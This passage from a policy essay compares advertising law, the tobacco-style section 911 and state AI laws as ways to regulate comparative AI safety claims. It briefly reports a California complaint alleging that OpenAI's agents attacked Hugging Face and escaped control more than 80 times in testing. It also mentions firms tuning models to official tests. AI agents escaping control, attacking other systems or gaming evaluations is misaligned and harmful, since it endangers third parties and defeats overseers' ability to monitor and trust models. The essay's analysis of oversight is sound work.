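New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in a US state according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Regulators could check a company's safety claims against the auditors' findings.

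States are also suing under older laws. Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, in June 2026, and eight more followed on 14 October. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the eight accused the company of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people that "many other AI products lack", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This comparative claim could be true even if the protections were inadequate.

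California sued OpenAI in November over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

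The complaint also relies on nuisance law, and the state's attorney general called OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Nuisance law may suit the case better than advertising law, because the attack by OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face whether or not it had believed OpenAI's safety claims.

The European Union has more specific rules on comparisons. Under a 2006 directive, an advertiser may compare its product with a competitor's only if the comparison is not misleading, the products meet the same needs, and the features compared are relevant, verifiable and representative. A claim to be "the safest AI company" would be hard to verify. A 2005 directive bans misleading claims to consumers more generally, and could cover a company's comparison of its product with its own earlier model. Neither directive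 requires the advertiser to show that total harm will fall.

### A lawful claim that section 911 would block

The FTC's rule differs from section 911 on three main points:

| | FTC rule | Section 911 |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The company must have evidence, but the FTC must bring a case and show that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported | The company must convince the FDA before it makes the claim |
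| Do effects on non-users count? | They do not make a true, well-supported claim unlawful | Yes, the product must benefit the whole population |
| Is monitoring after sale required? | Not by the rule itself | Yes, with reports to the FDA |

The FTC can sometimes go further when it challenges a company's conduct instead of its claims. An FTC staff article describes a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition software wrongly identified shoppers as thieves. The shoppers harmed had never chosen the software. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to test the software's accuracy before using it or to monitor it afterwards.

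Suppose a company advertises a companion chatbot for teenagers as causing half as much serious harm as the market leader, and has excellent evidence from ordinary use. The leader causes 2 serious harms per 10,000 users a year, and the new chatbot causes 1. The advertising persuades 100,000 teenagers to switch and attracts another 200,000 who would otherwise have used no chatbot. Chatbots then cause 30 serious harms a year among these 300,000 teenagers, up from 20 before the advertising.

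The claim is true and the company had evidence for it, so it would probably be lawful under the FTC's rule. Under a rule like section 911, a regulator that expected these numbers should refuse the claim, because total harm would rise by half. If only 50,000 newcomers joined, total harm would fall to 15, and refusing the claim would keep teenagers on the more dangerous chatbot. A regulator would have to predict uptake before the campaign began, and the FDA did not manage to produce a numerical prediction even for ZYN.

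### Free speech

The First Amendment protects truthful advertising, though less strongly than political speech. Tobacco and e-cigarette companies have argued that section 911 violates the amendment, but two federal appeals courts have upheld the section, the Sixth Circuit in *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States* in 2012 and the District of Columbia Circuit in 2019.

In the second case, the e-cigarette maker Nicopure and an industry group argued that statements such as "safer than cigarettes" were accurate and useful to smokers who wanted to switch. They cited Public Health England's finding that e-cigarettes were about 95% less harmful than cigarettes. They also argued that the law targeted the message, because the same product faced a lower standard if the company didn't make the claim.

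Pillard (2019), writing for a unanimous panel in *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. Food & Drug Administration*, rejected these arguments. She reasoned that a seller's words are evidence of what a product is for, so the government can regulate a copper bracelet differently if someone sells it as a cure for arthritis. She also reasoned that even if section 911 restricted speech, it was a reasonable way to protect the public, because nicotine is addictive, the risks are complex, and consumers had misunderstood earlier claims despite disclaimers. Companies could still make a claim once they had shown that it was true and that consumers understood its limits.

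Pillard also quoted *Discount Tobacco* on claims that mislead because they increase "the aggregate number of people (especially juveniles) who use tobacco". But that passage is about people who wrongly think an unsafe product is relatively safe. A harder question is whether the government may suppress a claim because too many people would act on it, even if the claim is true and everyone understands it. The court did not have to address that question directly, because the industry had submitted no application with evidence of how consumers understood its claims.

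The ruling also shows that putting the burden of proof on the company can keep useful information from the people who need it. In 2019 the court accepted the FDA's view that there was not enough evidence to say whether e-cigarettes helped people quit smoking. Cochrane now has high-certainty evidence that they work better than nicotine replacement, yet no e-cigarette company has permission to advertise a lower risk. Only the companies could apply for that permission, even though smokers needed the information.

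AI developers would have a stronger case than Nicopure did. A chatbot that helps with spreadsheets is not inherently dangerous in the way a cigarette is, and AI has no comparable fifty-year history of deceptive health claims. A law that required permission for every AI safety claim would probably be too broad. A law limited to driving, medical advice and products for children would have a better chance of being upheld, especially if Congress first gathered evidence that people misunderstand the claims. US law already treats much of the software sold for diagnosing disease as a medical device, based on what the seller says it is for.

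### Would a section 911 for AI work?

The FDA took 26 months to decide on ZYN, which stayed largely the same. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model several times in a year. By the time a regulator approved a comparison between two models, both might have been replaced. A regulator could instead approve the method of comparison and let companies publish new results without seeking approval again, as long as they reran the test after any substantial change. But companies would then design their models to do well on the official test, as cigarette makers did with the FTC's smoking machine. The regulator would therefore have to keep checking the test results against results in actual use.

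A rule based on measured harm needs an agreed way to measure it. For cars, crashes and injuries per mile are good enough to start with, provided every company reports its miles. For chatbots, an undesired answer is only a rough guide to whether anyone was hurt. For catastrophic risks, there may be no events to count until it is too late to prevent the harm. Such a rule could therefore start with self-driving cars, but would be premature for claims that one model is better aligned than another.

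Section 911 is mainly about health and gives little weight to smokers' enjoyment. But AI systems help people work, learn and get medical advice, so a population test that counted only harm could block a claim for a product that left most people better off. The FTC's six factors are better here because they include the benefits of a true claim. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* argues for weighing claims this way. It gives the example of breakfast cereals, where advertisements about health benefits increased competition and public knowledge, and would have done little harm if they had been wrong. The argument works well for a chatbot that checks grammar, but less well for one that advises suicidal teenagers, because a false claim about it could lead to serious harm.

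A regulator could refuse a comparative safety claim without taking the product off the market. People could keep using an AI product while its maker gathered evidence, as they used ZYN before the FDA allowed its claim. They would lose the comparison, which matters most when the product really is much safer than the alternative. The regulator could reduce that loss by setting a short deadline for decisions or by publishing comparisons itself.

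Controlling advertisements would do least for people who never use the product, such as hospital patients when someone uses a model to attack the hospital's computers. Protecting them means deciding whether the company may release the model, and with what safeguards. The three main AI bills before Congress in early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, take that approach. According to the publication Transformer, they would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave comparative advertising mostly to the FTC and the states.
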